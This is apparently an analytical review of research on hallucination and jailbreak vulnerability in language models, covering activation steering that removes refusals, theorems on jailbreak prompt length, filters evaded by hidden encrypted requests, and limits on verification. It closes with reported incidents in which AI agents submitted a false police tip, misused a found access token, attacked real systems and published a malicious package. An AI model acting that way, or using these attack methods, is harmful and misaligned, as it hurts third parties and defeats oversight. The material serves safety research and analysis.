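If over-compliance caused both weaknesses, making a model more truthful should also make it safer. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found the opposite in Llama 3 8B. They trained a small add-on with wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, so that it pushed the model's activations towards false answers. They then applied the push in reverse and gave the model harmful requests from two other benchmarks:

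| Strength of steering towards truth | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Mild steering changed little, while strong steering raised accuracy by about 12 points but removed most of the model's refusals. Strong steering may have damaged the model in other ways too, since one of the published responses begins "I'm't excited to talk about". A developer would be unlikely to release a model in that state, so the table is better evidence of what is connected inside the model than of how much ordinary improvements in accuracy would weaken refusals.

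Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to an overlap between attention heads that support false answers and heads that support refusals. When they disabled the 20 heads with the most overlap, the model gave many more harmful answers. This is good evidence that those heads help the model refuse, but weaker evidence that they also cause hallucination, because the test measured only harmful answers.

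Their remedy protects refusal during fine-tuning. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features for refusal in the shared heads, and discard those that also relate to false answers. The remaining features define a set of directions, $S$. If $g$ is the change that an ordinary training step would make, the protected step uses

$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_S(g) ,$$

where $\Pi_S(g)$ is the part of the change that lies along those directions. The model can still learn, but not by altering the features that it uses to refuse.

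After training on harmless common-sense questions, the protected model gave harmful answers to 0.6 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 2.9 percent for a model that had standard lightweight fine-tuning. Its average accuracy was about one point lower. When the researchers added harmful examples equal to a tenth of the training data, the protected model's rate rose to 4.0 percent and the other model's rose to 55.2 percent.

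The protected model also scored slightly higher than the original on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA (36.5 percent versus 34.8). So a model can become a little more truthful without losing its refusals. But the researchers tested the protection during fine-tuning, not during the strong steering that caused the trade-off.

In other experiments, reducing one weakness also reduced the other. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, tested two older models that process images as well as text. Two methods for reducing hallucination cut the success rate of one jailbreak against LLaVA-1.5 from 82 percent to 35 and 31 percent. Two prompts designed to prevent jailbreaks also raised the model's accuracy on a visual hallucination benchmark from 20 percent to 32 and 30 percent.

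These effects are large, but they don't require a common cause. A prompt that urges a model to be careful might improve its answers to both trick questions and harmful requests. The benchmarks also don't measure how often the defences made the model refuse harmless requests.

The accompanying theory is less persuasive. It treats a jailbreak as a search for inputs that make a harmful answer likely, and a hallucination as a search for inputs that concentrate the model's attention in the wrong place. Jin and colleagues derive one result in which the two losses converge and another in which their gradients align, but the first requires a parameter, $\lambda$, to approach zero, and the second requires it to be large. Models also hallucinate without anyone searching for an input that causes it, for example when they invent a person's birthday.

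Steering Llama 3 towards truth made it less safe, while hallucination fixes made LLaVA-1.5 safer. A single cause can't easily explain both results. A better explanation is that truthfulness and refusal depend on some of the same components, so changing those components can affect both, and whether it helps or harms depends on the change.

### One method for both problems

In *ARREST*, Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026) attribute both weaknesses to "representational misalignment", meaning that a model's activations differ from those of a better-behaved reference. They train a small network, with about 33 million weights, to correct the activations at one layer while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They train a second network to distinguish corrected activations from reference ones, and train the first to make the two harder to distinguish.

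The reference for truth is the same model's activations when its prompt includes the right answer. The reference for safety is the activations of the model's chat version, which has had alignment training. The method raised the Llama 2 7B base model's accuracy on trivia from 12.6 to 46.7 percent. The gain was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, from 21.0 to 26.9 percent, and a simpler method in which the model reviews its own answers did slightly better.

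The stronger version of ARREST cut attack success against the Llama 2 base model from 84 to 46 percent on AdvBench. Attack success against the ordinary chat version was 0.2 percent. Across four models and four benchmarks, the chat versions had lower attack success in 15 of 16 comparisons.

Dasgupta and colleagues reply that this measure favours chat models because it counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. They have a point. In one test, another model classified 99 percent of the corrected model's responses as refusals with an explanation, yet the measure counted 19 percent as successful attacks.

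ARREST is a single method, but it trains separate correctors for truth and safety and tests each only on its own task. The results therefore don't show whether correcting one weakness affects the other, and using the same method for both doesn't mean they share a cause.

### Where the two weaknesses come apart

*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates hallucinations from jailbreaks by intent and by what triggers them, but it also traces jailbreaks partly to incomplete training data and uncertainty in generation, which are familiar causes of hallucination. Intent is also a poor way to separate the two, since the question about ibuprofen could come from a confused patient or a troublemaker.

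A better argument for separating the two weaknesses is that each can occur without the other. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on hallucination about rare facts without assuming an adversary. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can't reliably state it, however well it resists manipulation.

Conversely, a model with perfect knowledge could still help a poisoner, and its help would be more dangerous because it would be accurate. The jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute tested reduced models' accuracy only slightly. Hallucination can even hinder an attacker, since a made-up recipe for a toxin probably won't work.

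The remedies differ too. Search can supply a fact that the medical assistant never learned, but it also exposes the assistant to web pages with hidden instructions. A filter for questions about weapons has no effect on whether the assistant gets a child's paracetamol dose right. A hospital therefore needs both kinds of protection, and has to check that neither undermines the other.

If the weaknesses had one main cause, models that hallucinate less should also tend to resist attacks better. The published rankings can't test this properly because they cover different models. Artificial Analysis measured recall in Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, whereas FAR.AI attacked the earlier Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison also depends on how recall is scored. Fable did better against attacks and had the higher net score on recall, which fits a common cause, but Gemini had a much lower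 hallucination rate, which would suggest otherwise.

With only two companies, the rankings for hallucination and adversarial vulnerability must either match or be reversed, so each result would occur half the time by chance. With four models, the rankings would still match completely by chance 1 time in 24. Even a match across many models wouldn't prove a common cause, because a company that spends heavily on reducing one weakness may also spend heavily on reducing the other.

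Studies of more models suggest that knowledge and resistance to attack don't improve together. Accuracy rose with training computation in the models that Ren and colleagues tested, whereas the UK AI Security Institute found that more capable models aren't reliably harder to attack. These studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough.

### What is causal and what is only analogy

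The evidence for a causal link comes from experiments that changed an input or a model and measured the result. Yao and colleagues showed that an adversarial input can cause a model to misstate a fact it has learned. Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a single change to Llama 3's activations can affect both truthfulness and refusal. The interventions on H-neurons also support a causal link, but they are less convincing because they lacked a control.

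Other links are only correlations. H-neurons predict false answers but may not cause them. The overlap between attention heads is also partly correlational, because disabling the shared heads tested only their role in refusal. The theorem about attention blocks, the theory of converging losses and the common design of ARREST's correctors are analogies. They show that researchers can describe or treat the two weaknesses in similar ways, not that one mechanism produces both.

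The two weaknesses most likely overlap in how a model decides whether to answer. A model that guesses a birthday and a model that complies with a jailbreak both respond when they should have declined. This fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that strengthening any one kind of refusal makes a model refuse more in general. Better training for that decision might help with both weaknesses, at least in small open models like those in these experiments. It wouldn't teach the medical assistant a drug interaction it has never seen, or help it recognise a poisoner who asks the same question as a worried parent.

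## What can be proved about the limits of alignment

Experiments on current models can't settle whether better training could ever remove either weakness completely. Several theorems address this question. Most are correct, but they prove less than people suggest when they cite some of them as proof that hallucination can't be stopped or that every safeguard must fail.

A proof that some failing input exists doesn't show that failures are frequent, or that an attacker can find them easily. For example, if a bicycle lock has four dials with ten digits each and only one combination opens it, a random guess will almost never work, but someone who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 40 tries.

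### A mixture of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component, $P_+$, and an ill-behaved one, $P_-$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+ .$$

The components are like groups of sources in the training data, such as medical textbooks and forums that sell miracle cures. The weight $\alpha$ is the ill-behaved component's share before the model reads a prompt, and alignment training is supposed to make it small.

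Every sentence gets a score between −1 and 1 for some behaviour, such as honesty. Wolf and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is above zero and that the ill-behaved component's average score stays at or below a negative number, $\gamma$, after any prompt. They also assume that the two components stay distinguishable, so that each sentence from the ill-behaved one provides, on average, more than $\beta$ units of evidence about where it came from. Some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, for any positive $\varepsilon$, and its length in sentences is

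$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right) .$$

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. After a prompt $s$, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

If the ill-behaved component is much more likely than the other to produce the prompt, its weight rises, and the model continues the prompt in the same manner. Each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds between the two components. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each sentence adds its evidence to a running total, the log-odds.

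Suppose each sentence adds one unit to the log-odds, meaning the ill-behaved component is about 2.7 times as likely as the other to write it. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, the log-odds start at −13.8. A weight of 99 percent corresponds to +4.6, so the attacker has to add 18.4 units, which takes 19 sentences. If $\alpha$ is one in a billion, a thousand times smaller, it takes 26, only seven more.

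Sharper separation between the components shortens the prompt. If both would write nearly the same sentences, each sentence is weak evidence about which one is at work. If the well-behaved component would almost never write a certain sentence, that sentence alone moves the odds a long way. At five units per sentence, the ill-behaved component is about 148 times as likely to have written it. The number of sentences needed to reach 99 percent is then much smaller:

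| Initial weight $\alpha$ | 1 unit per sentence | 2 units | 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 in a million | 19 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 in a billion | 26 | 13 | 6 |

Some common defences make the adversarial prompt longer but don't rule it out. If the developer samples $n$ answers and shows only the best, the attacker needs another $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences, which is seven when $n = 1000$ and $\beta = 1$. Under some further assumptions, a fixed instruction to behave well lengthens the necessary prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's good replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to supply more text to outweigh them.

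Wolf and colleagues tried this on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They couldn't extract a real ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, about as many as the theory predicted, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Such prompts may therefore take little effort to find for someone who can train a badly behaved copy. But being disagreeable is very different from giving accurate instructions for a weapon, and the theorem covers only the next sentence, not a long answer.

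### Whether real models are mixtures

The mixture equation assumes very little, because one can split any distribution into two parts in many ways. The result depends mostly on the other conditions, which require the ill-behaved component to stay ill-behaved after every prompt and to remain distinguishable however long the text gets.

A model can misbehave occasionally without meeting these conditions. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a one in a million chance of being harmful, regardless of what came before, so no prompt makes harm more likely. This model has no ill-behaved component with a fixed weight $\alpha$ above zero. Such a component would write long runs of harmful sentences fairly often, and the whole model would have to write them at least $\alpha$ times as often as the component does. But each additional sentence makes a run a million times less likely, so for any $\alpha$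 above zero, a long enough run is too unlikely for the model to contain such a component.

Alignment training seldom makes any output impossible. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) analyses the limits that arise when training preserves support, meaning that it reduces no output's probability to zero. LLMs normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so a harmful text nearly always remains possible. A nonzero probability alone doesn't satisfy the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, which requires a whole component that keeps its weight and responds to the prompt.

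Real models adapt to their context and must do so to be useful. Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking largely from the style of the text, which is close to what the mixture theory assumes. But Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. In a mixture, harmful text makes further harmful text more likely, and this training is meant to break that link. The theorem therefore explains well why some jailbreaks work, but it doesn't prove that every possible training method leaves a model vulnerable to them.

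Wolf and colleagues mention limiting the length of prompts as a possible defence in theory. However, their formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack to succeed, and a shorter attack may exist. A limit would protect the medical assistant only if the developer also knew the most evidence that a single sentence could add.

### The alignment paradox

Alignment training might shrink the ill-behaved component (lower $\alpha$) while making it easier to distinguish from the other one (higher $\beta$). For two behaviours, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about five times as large in the chat model as in its base model. They leave the general idea as a conjecture. If training cut $\alpha$ from one in 1,000 to one in a billion but raised $\beta$ from 1 to 5, the prompt would shrink from 12 sentences to 6.

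West and Aydin (2024) argue more broadly in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for adversaries to misalign it. A model that has learned a sharp distinction between good and bad gives an attacker something precise to reverse. If developers leave a little misalignment in the model, a long enough jailbreak can amplify it, but removing it sharpens the distinction that an attacker can reverse.

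*The AI Alignment Paradox* describes two ways besides jailbreaks to get misaligned answers from a model. Someone with access to the model's activations can push them along the direction that separates good from bad, much as researchers have done with refusal. An outsider can also train a second model to rewrite the first one's answers to suit different values. A well-aligned model is useful for this because it can supply high-quality training examples, and nothing inside it can prevent the later editing.

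The paradox is possible but far from inevitable. In the formula, alignment training shortens the prompt an attacker needs only if it raises $\beta$ by a larger factor than it raises the log-odds the attacker must overcome. In the example above, the log-odds rose from 11.5 to 25.3, a factor of 2.2. If $\beta$ had only doubled, the prompt would have grown from 12 sentences to 13.

Wolf and colleagues also found that the base model was easy to provoke, so skipping alignment training would not solve the problem. The best-defended commercial systems have become harder to attack, but this is partly due to filters outside the model, which the paradox doesn't cover.

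### Truths chosen to defeat the model

The most general impossibility claim about hallucination comes from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can compute. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) consider models that a computer can run and that answer every input. They define a truth as a function with exactly one correct output for each input, and a hallucination as any departure from it. They prove that, for any list of models that a program can generate, there is a computable truth on which every model on the list hallucinates.

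The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put the models in rows and the questions in columns. Then define the truth so that it differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on down the diagonal:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
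| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The rows include every stage of every model's training, so more training doesn't help. Xu and colleagues then strengthen the result. Because an answer can be any string of text, the correct answer to each question can be chosen to differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, which makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

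This argument is weaker as a claim about the real world because the truth is defined after the models, so that it differs from their answers. The safe dose of paracetamol doesn't depend on what a model answers. The theorem proves that no training method can succeed for every conceivable truth. It doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable for the particular facts that a patient asks about, although Xu and colleagues conclude that it is inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it.

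No model can correctly answer every question that has a definite answer. The halting problem asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model forced to answer yes or no to whether programs stop must be wrong about infinitely many of them. If it were wrong about only finitely many, one could store the right answers for those programs in a table. The model and the table together would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

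This theorem suits the purpose better because the correct answers were not chosen to contradict the model. But it still allows a model to be right about every program its users ever ask about. It also assumes that the model must answer.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. They also accept that their theorem about individual models doesn't apply to a model that gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a database.

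### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the result by Xu and colleagues but argue that it has no practical importance, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose question number $i$ comes up with probability $1/2^i$, and a model is wrong about every question after the 20th. The model is wrong about infinitely many questions, but together they come up less than once in a million times.

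With enough correct training examples, one algorithm can provably make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are and however the questions are distributed. It memorises the training questions with their answers and returns an empty string for any other question. This works because the number of short questions is finite, so a large enough training set will contain nearly all the short questions people ask, and very long questions are rare enough to ignore.

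The method needs an impractical amount of data. For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, the formula gives more than $10^{30}$ examples. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the method, but use it to argue that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than diagonalisation, which seems right. The statistical bound for base models is more useful to a developer because it gives a minimum hallucination rate, which depends on facts that appear only once in the training data.

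Suzuki and colleagues assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, but an attacker could choose questions that the model hasn't memorised. Even without attackers, a small probability of failure can produce many failures, as Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*.

### What abstention costs

A model can avoid every false answer by always abstaining, but it would then be useless. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how many questions a model can answer if it must never be wrong. The model may output yes, no or "abstain", and must respond to every question in finite time.

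Two sets with no members in common are computably inseparable if no program that always stops can output yes for every member of the first and no for every member of the second. Imamura proves that, for certain inseparable pairs of sets of questions, a computable model that is never wrong can't answer every question in both sets. If it could, its answers would separate the two sets, which is impossible by definition.

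In a consistent mathematical theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, for example, some statements have a proof and others have a disproof, but Kurt Gödel showed that some can be neither proved nor disproved. The provable and disprovable statements are computably inseparable, which means that no algorithm can sort all statements into two groups with every provable one in the first and every disprovable one in the second. Any model that never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof. It must abstain on infinitely many of them, because a lookup table could supply the answers to any finite number.

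A model cannot always avoid this by searching for a proof and a disproof at the same time. The search succeeds if either exists, but runs forever if neither does. A model that must eventually respond therefore has to abandon some searches, and any computable rule for doing so will abandon some that would have found a proof or disproof.

Imamura notes that the obstacle disappears for some simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and that the theorem doesn't estimate how often deployed models hallucinate. The theorem also doesn't apply to a finite set of questions, because a table can store all the answers. The number of pairs of licensed drugs is large but finite, so nothing in computability theory prevents the medical assistant from being right about every pair. If it has to abstain about an interaction, it probably never learned the fact or can't tell whether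 it did.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter usually has far less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a hostile model could exploit this. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

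The proof hides an encrypted harmful request in the choices that any writer makes at random, such as whether to write "doctor" or "physician". The encrypted request looks random to anyone without the key, so the prompt looks just like an innocent one. The model in the proof recovers the choices, works out the key, decrypts the request and obeys it.

Ball and colleagues keep the key from the filter by using a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver has to square a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number $n$. The puzzle's maker knows the two prime factors of $n$ and can use them to skip most of the work.

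With $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, squaring 2 ten times and keeping the remainder after division by $n$ each time gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The puzzle's maker divides 1,024 by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, keeps the remainder 4, and gets $2^4 = 16$ at once. With enormous primes and far more squarings, only the model has enough time to finish, not the filter.

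The theorem assumes that such puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that it can't inspect the model's internals during use. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour is contrived. Two further theorems cover slower and more powerful filters, but in these the model colludes with the attacker using a secret or public key. The results are most relevant to a hospital that puts its own filter around a model it doesn't trust.

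One proof about filters that read a model's answers shows that a harmful model can imitate a harmless one so well that no efficient filter can tell their outputs apart, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. In this proof, the harm is hidden in a puzzle. This is a reasonable picture of an answer whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, but a poor one of a recipe for a toxin, which a filter can recognise from the text.

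Ball and colleagues prove that no way of building efficient external filters works for every possible model. Their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe is stronger than their proofs support, since an ordinary model may not be able to solve hidden puzzles. Their warning is still sensible, because real attackers use encodings that a model can read and its filter can't. Anthropic's newer classifiers include a probe of the model's activations, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A probe might detect a request once the model has decoded it, though this isn't guaranteed.

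### A Gödel-style argument about guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any policy will fail to stop some adversarial prompts. The paper's central theorem concerns checkers, which are programs that accept a statement only when they can verify a proof of it. For any checker, there is a true statement about the forbidden prompts that it can never verify.

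The proof follows a 1974 argument by Gregory Chaitin. The truth in question has the form "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for a very large $n$. A program could then search all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted a proof of this statement for some prompt, and output that prompt. The program needs only some fixed code and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits when $n$ is a million. It would therefore be much shorter than $n$ bits but output a prompt that only programs longer than $n$ bits can output, which is a contradiction.

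For prompts of unlimited length, the argument works if the checker never accepts a false statement. But the true statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, whereas a guardrail only has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden.

Vassilev's theorem can't prove that every filter fails, because it also applies to policies that a filter can enforce perfectly. Suppose the hospital forbids all prompts of more than 100 characters. A filter that counts characters enforces this policy perfectly. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the theorem still applies, and there are still truths about program length that no checker can establish.

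The version for real models, which limit prompt length, has a further problem. The proof considers two cases, and in one of them the statement about program length is false, so failing to prove it is not a limitation. A finite set of prompts is also decidable in principle from a complete list, although nobody could write the list down.

Vassilev's proofs also don't show how hard attacks are to find. They set no bound on the number of attempts an attacker needs, and Vassilev acknowledges that they give attackers no recipe. The paper advises defenders to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy against them, which assumes that searching is worthwhile. Measured attack costs, which differ more than 200-fold between leading models, are much better evidence of how hard attacks are to find.

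The paper's informal argument, that attackers can exploit the ambiguity of language, is more convincing. For example, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief.

Großmann describes a related result by Mattsson and colleagues (2026), which shows that if an AI can't tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign users also helps the malicious ones. The reason is almost trivial, but the medical assistant faces this problem whenever someone who claims to be a nurse asks about fatal overdoses.

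### Certifying one system instead of all systems

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines an alignment property as a set of acceptable input-output functions. If some functions are acceptable and others aren't, Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a universal verifier, an algorithm that decides whether any given program is aligned, meaning that its function is in the set. Testing can't replace such a verifier, because a violation on a single untested input is enough to put a program outside the set.

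Real models accept prompts of limited length, so someone could in principle check every input, but there are far too many. Großmann notes that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

These results concern the worst case, and Großmann agrees that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. A developer can choose a design that is easy to check and doesn't have to certify an arbitrary program. For example, ordinary software enforces the rule that the hospital's assistant can send data only to the patient's own screen, whatever the model outputs.

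A 2024 proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI would extend this approach to richer norms by combining a formal specification of safety, a model of the world and a verifier. The guarantee would be only as good as the specification and the world model. For the medical assistant, the world model would have to describe formally how drugs affect patients, accurately enough to predict which answers would hurt someone.

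## Why good values do not guarantee good outputs

Even if a developer solved the specification problem and gave a medical assistant exactly the norms that the hospital wants, some of its answers would still harm patients. To apply a general norm to a particular case, the model needs facts about the case and must decide whose requests count. For example, to apply the norm "Never recommend a drug that the patient is allergic to" to amoxicillin, the model must know that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin and that this patient is allergic to penicillin.

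### What a value-guided output requires

A model's outputs reliably follow the intended values only if the model's relevant beliefs are true, it applies its norms to the case at hand, and the instructions it obeys come from someone entitled to give them. A model can give a good answer without meeting these conditions, for example by correctly guessing a dose it never learned, but a developer can't guarantee that such guesses will be right.

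A false belief can lead a model with good values to give harmful advice. Russinovich and colleagues imagine a response that recommends amoxicillin for everyone with a penicillin allergy, then warns against it for anyone allergic to any antibiotic. If a medical AI assistant wrongly treats amoxicillin as unrelated to penicillin, it can check the patient's allergies, correctly apply its norm against recommending drugs the patient is allergic to, and still recommend one that causes a severe reaction. Strengthening the norm wouldn't help, because the error comes from the assistant's false belief about the drug.

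A model can also have the right facts and fail to apply a norm to them. In another example from the same article, a model summarises a meningitis protocol and gives the antibiotic and its dose but leaves out the steroid, even though the full protocol is in its input. Every statement in the summary is true. A user can cause this kind of failure on purpose with a jailbreak. For example, someone who wants to hurt an allergic relative says the question is for a novel, and the model gives accurate information without applying its norm against helping with harm. Sometimes two norms conflict. Millière (2023) points out in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that withholding dangerous knowledge can be dishonest even when harmlessness requires it.

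Failures of authority can also occur without an attacker. Russinovich and colleagues describe a customer service model that receives an internal price list along with a customer's email and sends the customer the whole list. In a hospital, a patient might upload an old letter containing a request for a receptionist to forward the full file to an insurer. An assistant with accurate medical beliefs and a sound norm of doing what it is asked might forward the file.

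Hallucination affects only the requirement that the model's beliefs be true, but an adversary can affect any of the three requirements. For example, an adversary could give the model a false belief through a web page that wrongly describes amoxicillin as safe for people with penicillin allergies. The page contains no command or forbidden topic, so a defence that looks for either would miss it.

These can all partly be seen as failures of belief, because a model that obeys a planted command has a false belief about who is speaking, but their remedies differ. An assistant can use a search engine to find out what amoxicillin is, but not to check whether the person asking is really a nurse.

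### The arithmetic of assurance

An agent has to get things right at every step of a task, so small error rates add up. If each step goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in $n$ steps is $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

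Real errors aren't independent. At an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, a run of 1,000 steps contains one error on average whether or not errors are independent, but if they come in bursts of ten, only about one run in ten contains any. Many errors also do no harm because something catches them in time. If the agent or a pharmacist corrects nine errors out of ten, the bottom row of the table applies instead of the middle one.

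Russinovich and colleagues point out that once a false statement has passed through several agents, it is hard to find out where it came from. This matters more than their warning that error becomes "multiplicative rather than additive" when agents pass work to each other. Strictly, the chances of being right multiply. Five agents that are each right 98 percent of the time are all right 90.4 percent of the time, slightly better than the 90 percent suggested by adding up five error rates of 2 percent.

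Testing can support only fairly modest claims about error rates. The sample of 3,000 clean answers that ruled out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 is one case of a general rule. If $n$ random tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, is

$$p \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n} ,$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure among the tests raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

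Suppose the hospital will accept at most a 1 percent chance of any error in a task of 1,000 steps. Each step can then fail at most about once in 100,000 times, and demonstrating this takes around 300,000 tests without a failure. At two minutes per test, a doctor would need 10,000 hours to check them. The hospital also can't save time by reusing questions after the developer trains the model on a failure they revealed, because a clean result on those questions no longer bounds the failure rate on new ones.

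The bound also holds only while the questions resemble those in the test. Suppose one question in a million is worded in a way that always gets the assistant to help a poisoner. A test with 3,000 random questions has a 0.3 percent chance of including such a wording. At 100,000 questions a day, the hospital would see about one failure every ten days. But if an attacker searches for such a wording, finds one and posts it online, and 1 percent of the next day's questions copy it, the assistant fails 1,000 times that day.

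### How false statements become acts

In a chat, a false statement usually does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. With an agent, it can do harm without a person acting on it. The model writes a command in a fixed format, such as one for submitting a form, and the surrounding software carries it out. The software then adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. If the medical assistant can order repeat prescriptions, an error about amoxicillin leads to an order at the pharmacy. It may also leave an entry in the patient's record, which doctors and later runs of the assistant will treat as fact.

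Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a recent example. In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on random web pages as part of a test. It reached a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, then filled in and submitted the tip form. The tip claimed that the writer had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the website contained no description.

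The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found it marked as spam and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. But Anthropic didn't discover the tip for ten weeks.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes a case in which an invented statement clearly became an act. The false tip probably didn't come from a mistaken belief. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, although it says further analysis may change this view. More knowledge about the murder wouldn't have prevented the tip. The model failed to apply a norm of honesty in a situation its instructions didn't cover. Those instructions, which ABC News quotes, banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything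 destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

Most of the other cases in the October report have even less to do with hallucination. In these cases, which Anthropic calls "persistence", a model that can't complete its task works around a restriction when it should stop. For example, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. The report is therefore good evidence that a model's text can lead to actions on a real website, but weak evidence that hallucination is often the cause.

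An earlier Anthropic assessment, from September, has better evidence about false beliefs. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models therefore started with false information from people entitled to instruct them.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had a similar name. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In this case, a false belief that the attack was authorised seems to have caused much of the harm.

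Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, but now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

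Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs from the environment without the earlier part of the task were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. The task had apparently biased how the model interpreted the evidence. Giving a model better information may therefore fail as a remedy, since a model in the middle of a task may explain the information away.

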